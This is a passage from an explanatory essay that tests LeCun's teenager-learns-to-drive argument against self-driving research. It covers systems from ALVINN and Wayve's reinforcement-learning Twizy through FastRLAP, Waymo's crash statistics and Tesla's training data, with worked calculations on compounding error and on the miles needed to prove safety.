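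The chip company Nvidia took up the same idea 25 years later with much more data and computing power. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow. They kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and trained a network to reproduce the driver's steering from the camera image. LeCun knew this approach well, having written a 2006 paper on end-to-end learning for off-road driving with two members of the later Nvidia team.

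On a typical drive from the team's office to a nearby town, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. On 10 miles of highway nobody had to intervene. But 98% is less impressive than it sounds. In simulated tests, Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving. If real interventions took as long, 98% would mean one every

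6 s ÷ 0.02 = 300 s,

or every five minutes.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a driver to copy. Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007), in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, used it to teach a real car to steer, with no simulator and no model of how the car responds. The computer already had a track to follow, so the car didn't have to find the road. Riedmiller's slides *Neural Reinforcment Learning for Control* give the details. The program received six numbers, including the car's distance from the track, how fast that distance was changing and the current steering angle, and could change only the steering angle. It received a penalty of 0.01 at each step unless the car was within 5 centimetres of the track and the program didn't change the steering angle. Straying more than 50 centimetres from the track counted as a failure and brought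 a penalty of 1. After less than 20 minutes of driving, with four people on board and a second controller in reserve, the car steered reasonably smoothly and without failures.

Much of the speed came from the algorithm. Older methods adjusted the network after each step and then discarded the step, whereas Riedmiller's stored every step and retrained the network on all of them together. On a small standard problem, moving a cart to keep a pole upright on top of it, his method found a working solution after about 200 attempts on average, compared with more than 100,000 for an earlier pair of networks that learned as they went.

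### Eleven attempts on a private road

The best-known of the fast learners also had to use a camera to find the road. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), from the London start-up Wayve, describes what the researchers believed was the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. The car, a Renault Twizy, is a two-seat electric vehicle that weighs 500 kilograms, and it drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road.

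Each attempt, or episode, ended when the safety driver took over as the car was leaving the lane, or when the car's speed passed 10 kilometres an hour. The safety driver then put the car back in the middle of the lane for the next episode.

The program received one image from a forward-facing camera on the roof, along with the car's speed and steering angle. In one version, it learned directly from the raw image. In the other, a second network, called a variational autoencoder, first compressed the image into a short list of numbers. The autoencoder learned by compressing images and trying to reconstruct them, so it needed no labels. Its training images came from five episodes in which the car moved at random.

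As output, the program chose a steering angle and a target speed, and ordinary control software worked the throttle to reach that speed.

The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. Since the rewards stopped as soon as the safety driver took over, their sum corresponded to the distance the car had travelled by then. The researchers therefore did not have to tell the program where the lane was or what a good line through a bend looks like. Formally, the program tried to maximise the expected value of

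r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount on later ones. The researchers set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps further on counted for only about a third as much as an immediate one. That is enough for staying in a lane, but a driver has to plan further ahead than that to change lanes before a junction.

The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients, trains two networks side by side. The first, the actor, chooses an action a in each situation s. The second, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that will follow from that action. After a step to a new situation s′, the critic's estimate should equal

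r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and a′ is the action the actor would choose next. If the episode has ended, the second term is zero. The algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce any mismatch, and adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. It also adds random noise to the actor's choices during training, because otherwise the car would never try anything new. The noise had to be mild enough for the safety driver to put up with. Between episodes the onboard computer ran 250 rounds of these adjustments in about 25 seconds.

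The critic partly addresses LeCun's complaint that reinforcement learners get little feedback. It uses the safety driver's rare interventions to produce an estimate for every moment before them, much like the internal sense of progress that Sutskever thinks people may have.

The researchers then tested each version on the same road, without the noise, and compared it with two programs that had learned nothing.

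| Program | Training | Interventions on the 250 m road |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| Learning from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes, 299 m | 1 |
| Learning from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes, 196 m | 0 |

During training, the successful car drove less than the length of the road, and its safety driver intervened at most 11 times. This was the same year that LeCun spoke of 10,000 cliffs.

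The 15 minutes don't include practice in simulation. Kendall and colleagues first built a simulator of country roads and used it to choose the algorithm and its settings, such as the discount, the amount of noise and the number of adjustments between episodes. The car's network started from random values, so it kept nothing from the simulator, but its designers already knew which algorithm and settings had worked there. Evolution may have similarly prepared the teenager to learn, on a far larger scale. The table also gives only each version's best performance on the road where the car had trained, so it doesn't show how well the car would have driven on a different road.

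Compressing the images cut the number of episodes from 35 to 11, though it had made little difference in the simulator. This fits LeCun's view that a machine will need less practice at acting in the world if it first learns what the world looks like. The team drew a similar lesson and suggested training the compressor in advance on ordinary dashcam video.

### A small car with a head start

In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a head start helps. Their car, a tenth of the size of a real one, had to get round a course as fast as possible using its camera. They pretrained a network on recordings of a different robot that people had driven slowly outdoors in other places. The network learned to pick out features that matter for getting around, such as obstacles and free space, and the researchers then froze it.

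On each new course, a person first drove the car round for one slow lap, which supplied a few checkpoints and some examples to learn from. The car then practised by itself, rewarded for its speed towards the next checkpoint and penalised for hitting things or getting stuck. When it got stuck, a simple script reversed it a short way at a random steering angle, so nobody had to rescue it.

Practice typically took less than 20 minutes. On a small indoor course with two hairpin turns, the car's best lap took 10.9 seconds, compared with 17 for the demonstration lap. A person driving with only the view from the car took 11.1 seconds, and an expert who could watch the car from outside took 7.3. On the other four real courses, the car's best lap ranged from 5% faster than the expert's to 55% slower, and the two laps closest to the expert's required about 30 minutes of practice.

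The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered on the indoor course. Without pretraining, the car took 233 seconds to complete its first lap, compared with 117 with the full system, and its best lap took 12.7 seconds. With a network pretrained to classify ordinary photographs, it completed its first lap in only 50 seconds, but its best lap took 19.7 seconds. A version that learned from 15 minutes of recorded expert driving, without practicing, could not complete a lap.

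Pretraining helped most when it resembled the task, but it did not replace practice. A teenager's years of walking, cycling and sitting in the passenger seat may help her learn to drive for the same reason. The version with no pretraining also learned, but more slowly, which suggests that prior experience saves only minutes on a task this narrow. It should help more when the learner faces situations that never came up in practice.

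### Why following a lane is not driving

The machines that learned to drive within minutes or hours learned to control the car, which people also learn within hours. People take far longer to learn to anticipate hazards.

The machines had little to do with other road users. ALVINN, Riedmiller's program and Nvidia's network controlled only the steering, so none of them could have braked for a pedestrian. The Twizy could control its speed, but Kendall and colleagues kept traffic out of its training. They commonly used an undo command, which restored the program to its state before an episode, when another driver wanted to use the road. Intersections were a problem from the start. At a fork, ALVINN's network could favour both branches at once, making the van's steering swing back and forth between them.

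In 1989, Pomerleau noticed another weakness in systems that learn by copying. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of her driving contain almost no examples of a car halfway off the road. When the system makes a small error and the car drifts to one side, the camera image looks a little different from anything in its training. Its next choice is then less reliable, and the car drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error.

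A simple model shows how quickly it can grow. Suppose the system makes T steering decisions on a drive, has a small probability ε of a serious error at each one, and never recovers after the first. An error at decision t spoils all the T − t decisions that follow, so the expected number of spoiled decisions is about

ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … + ε ≈ εT²/2.

If the system could always recover at once, the number of spoiled decisions would be only εT. A system that makes ten decisions a second, errs once in 10,000 decisions and cannot recover will spoil 18 decisions on average in a one-minute drive, which puts it off course for 1.8 seconds. In a two-minute drive the average is 72, because doubling the length of the drive quadruples the number. A system can therefore match the human driver almost perfectly on recorded frames and still leave the road soon after it starts driving.

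Pomerleau dealt with this by faking the missing examples. His software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be off-centre, and paired each with the steering that would bring it back. Nvidia's team did much the same with two extra cameras, computing the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. This works well for teaching a system to recover when it drifts out of its lane. Examples of mistakes in traffic, such as braking too late behind a truck, are much harder to fake because other drivers would have reacted to the mistake. Even Nvidia's shifted images distorted anything that stuck up from the ground, including other cars.

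Another remedy is to let the learner make its own mistakes while an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, much as a parent in the passenger seat corrects a teenager. *Deep AutoRally* compares this method, known as DAgger, with plain copying on a small off-road car. DAgger did better on tasks with a clear objective when the expert was a control program that could be consulted at any time. For complex tasks with a human expert, the researchers preferred plain copying.

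Kendall and colleagues favoured reinforcement learning because the learner practises recovering from its own errors. But it learns only from errors that happen, and the team noted that as a car improves, interventions become rare and it has less to learn from. To learn from the remaining errors, the car would have to make them, and nobody wants it to do so even once.

Neither approach can learn to handle rare events from only a few hours of data. Suppose a mattress falls off the truck ahead once in every 10,000 hours of driving. The chance that this appears in 72 hours of recordings is about 0.7%. The chance that it happens during a teenager's 50 hours of practice is 0.5%, so she almost certainly won't have practiced for it either. She may not handle it well, given how often new drivers crash, but she has seen things fall and knows roughly how a mattress will behave. A network that has learned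 only to match steering angles to pictures of lanes has no comparable knowledge.

### Using video in place of practice

If prior experience is what carries a driver through such events, engineers can try to supply it. Applied Intuition, a company that makes software for self-driving vehicles, has done roughly what Wayve's researchers suggested in 2018. Herau (2026), in *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, describes a model that his company pretrained on about two million clips of dashcam video from the internet. The clips came without labels, so existing AI models served as teachers. One estimated the three-dimensional shape of the scene, another identified roads, vehicles and people, and a third tracked moving objects. The teachers processed each whole clip, while the new model received only the first few frames and had to predict what the teachers would report about the rest. It thus learned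 to anticipate how a street scene will develop, much as LeCun says a world model should. (Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop, applies a related idea to robot arms.)

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to plan a path and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. With a tenth of the labelled driving data, it scored 81.4 out of 100, which Herau says matches other pretrained models fine-tuned on all of it. With all the labels, it scored 85.2 and beat some systems that use several cameras or lidar. This is good evidence that watching other people drive can replace a large share of the labelled examples, and it weakens LeCun's 2022 remark that nobody had really succeeded in pretraining on video.

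It is weaker evidence about driving, because NAVSIM never makes a model cope with the results of its own earlier choices. The model proposes a path for the next few seconds of a recorded scene, and the benchmark checks that path for things such as collisions and progress, so errors have no time to compound. The comparison Byrnes proposed, by contrast, would end with 30 hours in a real car.

HyprLabs, a start-up based in San Francisco and Paris, announced in a press release that a car with five cameras and a single onboard computer had driven a 20-minute route through downtown San Francisco after 1,600 hours of "driving exposure" (HYPRLABS, 2025). The company uses no detailed maps, hand-written rules or simulators. Its system first learns from recordings of people driving, then drives under supervision while a person corrects it, and later learns from selected experience from the whole fleet.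 The company says the system starts with "zero prior knowledge", though it learns from human drivers before it begins supervised driving.

Downtown San Francisco is far harder to drive in than a private road, and 1,600 hours is far less than the billions of hours that LeCun attributes to Tesla. It is also 80 times his teenager's 20 hours, though less than 2% of her waking life. But one 20-minute route reveals very little about reliability. At their average speed, the new drivers in Virginia had about one crash per 290 hours of driving, counting even minor crashes. A driver who crashed 100 times as often would still complete a 20-minute drive without a crash nine times out of ten. HYPRLABS also didn't report how often a person had to correct the car, and without that figure there isn't enough evidence to claim that the system learned to drive in the city from 1,600 hours.

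Wayve has grown from the Twizy experiment into a company backed by SoftBank, Nvidia, Uber and Microsoft. It said that its software had learned to drive on American roads within a few weeks, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia and Softbank-Backed Self-Driving Startup Races Toward Market*. The claim bears on whether what a system learns in one place carries over to another, which the early experiments never tested. If a model from London needs only a little extra practice to drive on the right, it must have learned something more general than the look of British streets.

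A few weeks is calendar time, so it doesn't show how many hours of extra practice the model needed. Twenty cars driving eight hours a day would collect 3,360 hours in three weeks, more than HyprLabs used in total. A Londoner who rents a car in Boston manages on the first afternoon, though perhaps nervously. Comparing the model with that driver would require knowing how many hours of American driving went into the model and how often its safety drivers took over before and after that training.

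### The fast learners on the five measures

None of these systems clearly fits premise 5 of LeCun's argument. Most had less practice than a teenager and learned much less. HyprLabs' car had more practice and attempted more, but its reliability is unknown. The experiments do undermine the idea that machines need enormous amounts of data to learn anything about driving. The amount they need seems to depend on how much of driving they have to learn and how well they have to do it.

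| System | Prior experience | Task-specific practice | Conditions handled | Reliability | Breadth of other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN (1991 version) | None | About 5 minutes of a person's driving | One kind of road per network, up to 20 mph | Up to half a mile at a time | None |
| Riedmiller's car (2007) | None, but a track to follow | Under 20 minutes | Steering along the track | No failures reported after training | None |
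| Nvidia's network (2016) | None | The lane-keeping part of 72 hours | Highways and local roads in varied weather; no turns or lane changes | Steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive | None |
| Wayve's Twizy (2018) | Settings chosen in a simulator | 15 minutes | 250 m of private road without traffic, up to 10 km/h | No interventions in the best test | None |
| FastRLAP (2023) | Recordings of another robot | One slow lap, then usually under 20 minutes per course | One course at a time, without traffic | A median of 0 to 3 collisions per lap, depending on the course | None |
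| HyprLabs' car (2025) | No maps, rules or simulators | 1,600 hours | A route through downtown San Francisco | One 20-minute route on the road; no count of corrections | None shown |
| Applied Intuition's model (2026) | About two million dashcam clips, plus the teachers' training | 10% or 100% of the labelled data | Recorded scenes | 81.4 or 85.2 out of 100 on recorded data | Estimates depth and motion, identifies objects |
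| Wayve's current software | Driving outside the US | A few weeks in the US | American roads | No rate to compare | None shown |

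## Waymo: reliable driving within limits

Unlike any of the fast learners, Waymo has a published record of driving in traffic without a human driver. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars now also carry passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and several other American cities. They crash much less often than people do in those cities, but they have almost no record of driving anywhere else.

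### A record of 271 million miles

On 24 September 2026, Waymo published crash figures for five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles there, with no human at the controls. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 82% estimate rests on far more evidence, because Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes against the 1,024 expected from the human benchmark, but only three serious ones against the 58 expected.

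Waymo builds this benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, so it excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense central streets tend to have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

The injury figures also need a correction, because police never hear about many crashes between human drivers, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal regulator. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If police see only 68 of every 100, the recorded human rate has to go up by a factor of 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without the correction, the benchmark would predict

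1,024 × 0.68 ≈ 696

injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison slightly harder on its cars.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the human total. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

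Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and the benchmark predicts 404. It is much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, where they had 88 and the benchmark predicts 169. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and someone ran into it from another direction in 24 more. According to the article, when the Waymo did contribute to a crash, it had nearly always been too cautious, for instance by stopping in a bad place.

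### The insurers' study

Waymo chose these methods and did the calculations itself, so an outside check is especially valuable. Researchers at IIHS published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the crash descriptions in the reports that self-driving companies must file with the regulator, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They concluded that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of the 736 crashes across all companies.

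That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymos about 40% less often than they rear-ended each other, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. This counts against the suspicion that Waymos brake oddly and so get rear-ended more often.

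The table gives the IIHS rates for each area in crashes per million miles, next to Waymo's own, later comparison for injury crashes.

| Area | Waymo, 2021–2024 | Human drivers, 2021–2024 | Waymo's injury crashes against its benchmark, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 84% fewer |

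Austin is the one city where Waymo did no better than human drivers, but its crash rate there is based on only two crashes in just over half a million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the later rate looks similar to those in other cities.

The gap between the two human benchmarks is harder to explain in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues' figure averages over the whole urbanised area, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's weighting is fairer if those streets are more dangerous for everybody, but it makes the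 headline percentage depend heavily on a model of where crashes happen. The two methods give different estimates of how much safer Waymo's cars are, but even against the lower human rate, Teoh and colleagues found that they had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

### Objections to the comparison

Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, is not persuaded by such averages. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he calls Waymo's claims overstated and writes that it will be years before anyone knows how robotaxis affect safety at scale. Until then, he expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, especially when a car puts schoolchildren in danger. Federal investigators are looking into a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Koopman's objection also matters for LeCun's argument,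 because a car can be safer than people on average and still make mistakes that no attentive teenager would make. Those mistakes would be a sign that it lacks some of a teenager's understanding.

Another complaint, made in Futurism's *Wreck Less*, is that Waymo's cars are carefully maintained and far newer than the average car on the road. Waymo's answer is a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. If those figures hold up, the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

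Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside, which left fewer people who could be hurt in a crash. Waymo replies that its benchmark counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%. A Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, so empty cars can't explain that drop. They can't explain the 68% drop in the IIHS study either, since that figure includes crashes without injuries.

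The human average also includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues note that it therefore describes how people actually drive rather than how well a person *could* drive. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those people drive. Taxi drivers might be another hard standard to beat. The organisation Impact NYC claims that Waymos have more crashes with a serious injury or death per mile than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. Waymo's total is only three serious crashes, so one or two more would change its rate considerably.

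*We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument before the IIHS study appeared, defended Waymo's figures but conceded that they would be more credible if they came from someone else. IIHS has now provided such figures, at least up to 2024, although its researchers still had to take the mileage from Waymo. Other companies publish no comparable mileage, so the result does not cover their cars.

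### Sensors, maps and remote help

A Waymo has more information than a human driver. It combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and carries a detailed map, made in advance, of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Learned models recognise other road users, predict what they will do and help to choose a path. Engineers train these models largely on recorded driving and use simulation to cover situations that rarely occur on the road, such as a mattress falling off a truck.

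Simulation also helps Waymo decide whether a new software version is ready. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo built the test, and the results depend on the simulated drivers reacting as real ones would.

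When a car can't interpret a situation, it can contact a person at a remote centre for more information. According to Waymo, these agents help the car interpret its surroundings, and an outside audit found that the arrangement still counts as autonomous by industry standards. Crash rates don't measure how often the cars contact these agents.

LeCun has said that such cars "cheat". He presumably means that they rely on extra sensors and maps, since a teenager learns with two eyes and can drive down a street that nobody has mapped for her. The criticism is fairer for the maps than for the sensors. Lidar gives the car a better view of its surroundings, but the car still has to decide what to do. A map gives the car information that a human driver works out on the spot, such as which lane turns left, and only in places that somebody has already mapped.

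These limits matter to anyone who takes Waymo as evidence about machine intelligence, though not to a passenger who just wants to arrive safely. Remote assistance seems to me to weaken that evidence more than the other limits do, because a person supplies judgement exactly where the car's own is insufficient.

### Does a Level 4 service answer LeCun?

Waymo's service is Level 4 because its cars need no driver but work only under set conditions. In October 2026 the cars served 24 square miles of Las Vegas, and the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in and around five other cities. None of the cities in its crash figures gets much snow. Waymo leaves freeway miles out of those figures because it has driven too few for a useful comparison with human drivers.

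Understanding AI describes a crash that happened after one car left these limits. On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past it before an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's benchmark includes only crashes in which another vehicle or person makes contact with the Waymo. Nothing touched the Waymo in this crash, so it would not have counted even on a city street. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it may favour a fleet whose typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place.

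LeCun's claim is about Level 5, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) confirms that no Level 5 vehicle exists yet. People still disagree about what Waymo's limits mean. LeCun's supporters could argue that Waymo has to prepare each new area before its cars can work there, whereas a human driver, like the Londoner in Boston, doesn't. A defender of Waymo could reply that a company that has to answer for every crash won't send its cars anywhere it hasn't tested them, even if they would cope.

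The service record doesn't show whether Waymo's cars could drive outside their limits, because Waymo keeps them inside. Even the car on US 101 may have stopped because its rules required it to, when it could have driven on. Waymo's growth suggests that much of what its cars learn carries over to new cities. In October 2026 it opened service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it had taken its first riders earlier that year. But as with Wayve's few weeks in America, the time taken doesn't show how much local mapping and testing was needed.

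### Miles to learn and miles to prove

The 271.3 million miles come from a taxi service run with software that Waymo had already judged fit to drive alone. Its engineers can learn from those miles, but the cars didn't need them in order to start. So although the distance takes nearly 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour, comparing that with a teenager's 20 hours doesn't measure the gap LeCun describes.

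Earlier test driving is a better guide to how much practice the system needed. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. At the same speed, that distance would take 52,000 hours, or roughly half of the teenager's waking life. The real total is higher, because testing continued for years before the public service began and this figure excludes simulated driving.

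Proving that a car is safe takes far more miles than this, because deaths are rare. Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal failure in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the car has to go so far without a death that a car with rate p would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

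Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes p equal to 0.0000000109, and

n ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show that their death rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Teenagers don't have to prove their safety statistically to get a licence. To show that her rate of fatal crashes was below her age group's 7.5 per 100 million miles, a teenager would need to drive about 40 million miles without a fatal crash. That would take 8,600 years at the pace of the Virginia teenagers in their first year of driving alone. Examiners give her a licence after a short test because they know roughly how people drive, but they have no such knowledge about a new kind of machine. Waymo's record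 also pools many versions of its software, so strictly speaking it isn't the record of any one driver.

### Have Waymo's cars been in fatal crashes?

Waymo's total is less than 4 million miles short of the 275 million, but RAND's calculation assumes no deaths, and two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by June 2026. Waymo told NBC Bay Area that in January 2025 a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit another vehicle, which then ran into an empty Waymo stopped in traffic. One person died and seven were hurt. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), citing local reporting, says another car hit the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove off.

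On a law firm's page, *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026) counts three fatal crashes through August 2026 and treats their causes as unproven. The third was in Dallas, outside the five areas and after the June cut-off. Alvarez (2026) describes Waymo as not at fault in the headline, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. In November, a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to a same-day report, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026).

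It is tempting to leave out the San Francisco and Tempe deaths, since Waymo's cars seem not to have caused either. But the human rate includes plenty of deaths in which one of the drivers was blameless, so they have to count on both sides. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect 2.96 deaths in 271.3 million miles. The chance of seeing two or fewer is

e^(−2.96) × (1 + 2.96 + 2.96²/2) ≈ 0.43.

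The confidence that Waymo's fatality rate is below that of human drivers is only about 57%. With two deaths on record, reaching 95% confidence would take about 578 million miles.

This is probably too harsh on Waymo, because Kalra and Paddock chose the 1.09 benchmark for cars that could drive anywhere in the country, and it counts deaths, not vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The IIHS study allows a closer comparison. Human drivers in its four areas, excluding freeways, were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes, and the same calculation gives 94% confidence that their true rate is lower. This comparison may be too generous, since Waymo's taxis seem to spend more of their time on slow streets. About half of their crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an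 hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo makes no claim about deaths and says it has driven too few miles to make one.

The gap is wider for teenage drivers, LeCun's own example. At the rate of drivers aged 16 to 19, Waymo's fleet would have been in about 20 fatal crashes instead of two. Slower roads may explain some of that difference, but hardly all of it.

### Waymo on the five measures

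| Measure | Waymo |
|---|---|
| Prior experience | No earlier life; lidar, radar, detailed maps and a system that engineers designed for driving |
| Task-specific practice | About 1.3 million test miles by 2015, then years of further testing and simulation; 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026, driven mostly as a service |
| Conditions handled | Parts of American cities, by day and night; little or no snow; few freeway miles; remote help in unusual situations |
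| Reliability | 82% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark; 68% fewer police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study; two fatal crashes by June 2026, apparently caused by others |
| Breadth of other skills | None beyond driving |

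## Tesla: whether more driving data is enough

Waymo opens its service one city at a time, whereas Tesla sells software that owners can use on almost any road as long as they supervise it. Tesla calls the software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and expects it to drive without supervision eventually. FSD uses eight cameras and no lidar. Tesla has millions of customers whose cars can record examples of driving, so it should be well placed to reach Level 5 if more data were enough.

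### Counting the hours

LeCun's claim that Tesla has billions of hours of training data is hard to check directly, because Tesla publishes miles, not hours. In late November 2026 its public counter showed 18.0 billion miles driven with FSD switched on, 7.17 billion of them in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. If the cars averaged 25 miles an hour in cities and 60 elsewhere, that comes to

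7.17 billion / 25 + 10.84 billion / 60 ≈ 470 million hours.

LeCun's "billions" implies at least two billion hours, which the cars would reach only if they averaged 9 miles an hour or less. Counting each of the eight cameras separately gives about 3.7 billion hours of video, but eight cameras filming the same junction don't provide eight times as much driving experience.

LeCun's figure looks more plausible if it includes manual driving in Teslas. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety statistics that the company compiled to seek approval for FSD in Europe, lists about 25 billion manually driven miles in North America in 2025 and 9 billion in Europe, counting only cars with features such as automatic braking. At the same speeds, that is about a billion hours in one year. Tesla's safety page gives a higher figure, over 30 billion manually driven miles a year in the US alone. So Tesla's cars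 have probably been on the road for billions of hours, but most of those hours never became training data.

### From the road to the training set

The public counter measures miles driven, not recordings. According to Amar Ujala, a car reports its mileage and driving mode when the driver puts it in park. The total also covers several years and many versions of the software, including some that Tesla replaced long ago.

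Video takes up far more space than a mileage report, so Tesla has to choose what to collect. Andrej Karpathy, who led the company's computer vision team until 2022, described the process in a 2021 conference talk. His team had written 221 "triggers", small programs that ran in customers' cars and flagged situations the network might be getting wrong, for instance when the camera and the radar that the cars then carried disagreed about an object. The flagged cars sent back short clips, the team labelled them and retrained the network, and then the search began again. The resulting training set held a million clips of ten seconds each, or

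1,000,000 × 10 s ≈ 2,800 hours.

That is 140 times as long as LeCun's teenager practises driving, but only about 3% of the time she has spent awake. The network that learned from those clips only had to recognise objects and judge their distance and speed, while other software did the driving. Tesla has since moved to a single network that turns camera images into steering and acceleration. This network probably needs much more data, but Tesla has not published how much.

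According to Tesla, this network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". The 18 billion FSD miles are a poor measure of the data available for this, because the software drove most of them and would only be copying itself. Those miles are still useful for finding mistakes, especially when the owner took over. The good examples come from people driving by hand, and Tesla selects unusual ones, including critical situations that most drivers never encounter.

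A network that only copies people is prone to compounding error. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, addressed this problem in a talk at a computer vision conference in October 2025. He described a simulator, a neural network trained on recordings from the fleet, that generates what the cameras would see if the car acted differently. Engineers can use it to test a new version of FSD on old recordings, and Elluswamy said it also allows reinforcement learning. Tesla has not disclosed how much of FSD's skill comes from reinforcement learning in the simulator.

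### Where the service stands

FSD in customers' cars is a Level 2 system. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions in October 2026, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Tesla correctly points out that an SAE level describes how a manufacturer divides responsibility between the driver and the system, not how capable the system is. The absence of a Level 5 car therefore partly reflects what companies are willing to promise. Tesla's taxis provide the best evidence of what its software can do without a driver.

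Tesla began its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each. Some cars now carry passengers with nobody else on board. In September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. By early December it was running in Austin and Dallas and was due in Miami on 10 December. The whole fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, which takes the number from a crowd-sourced tracker.

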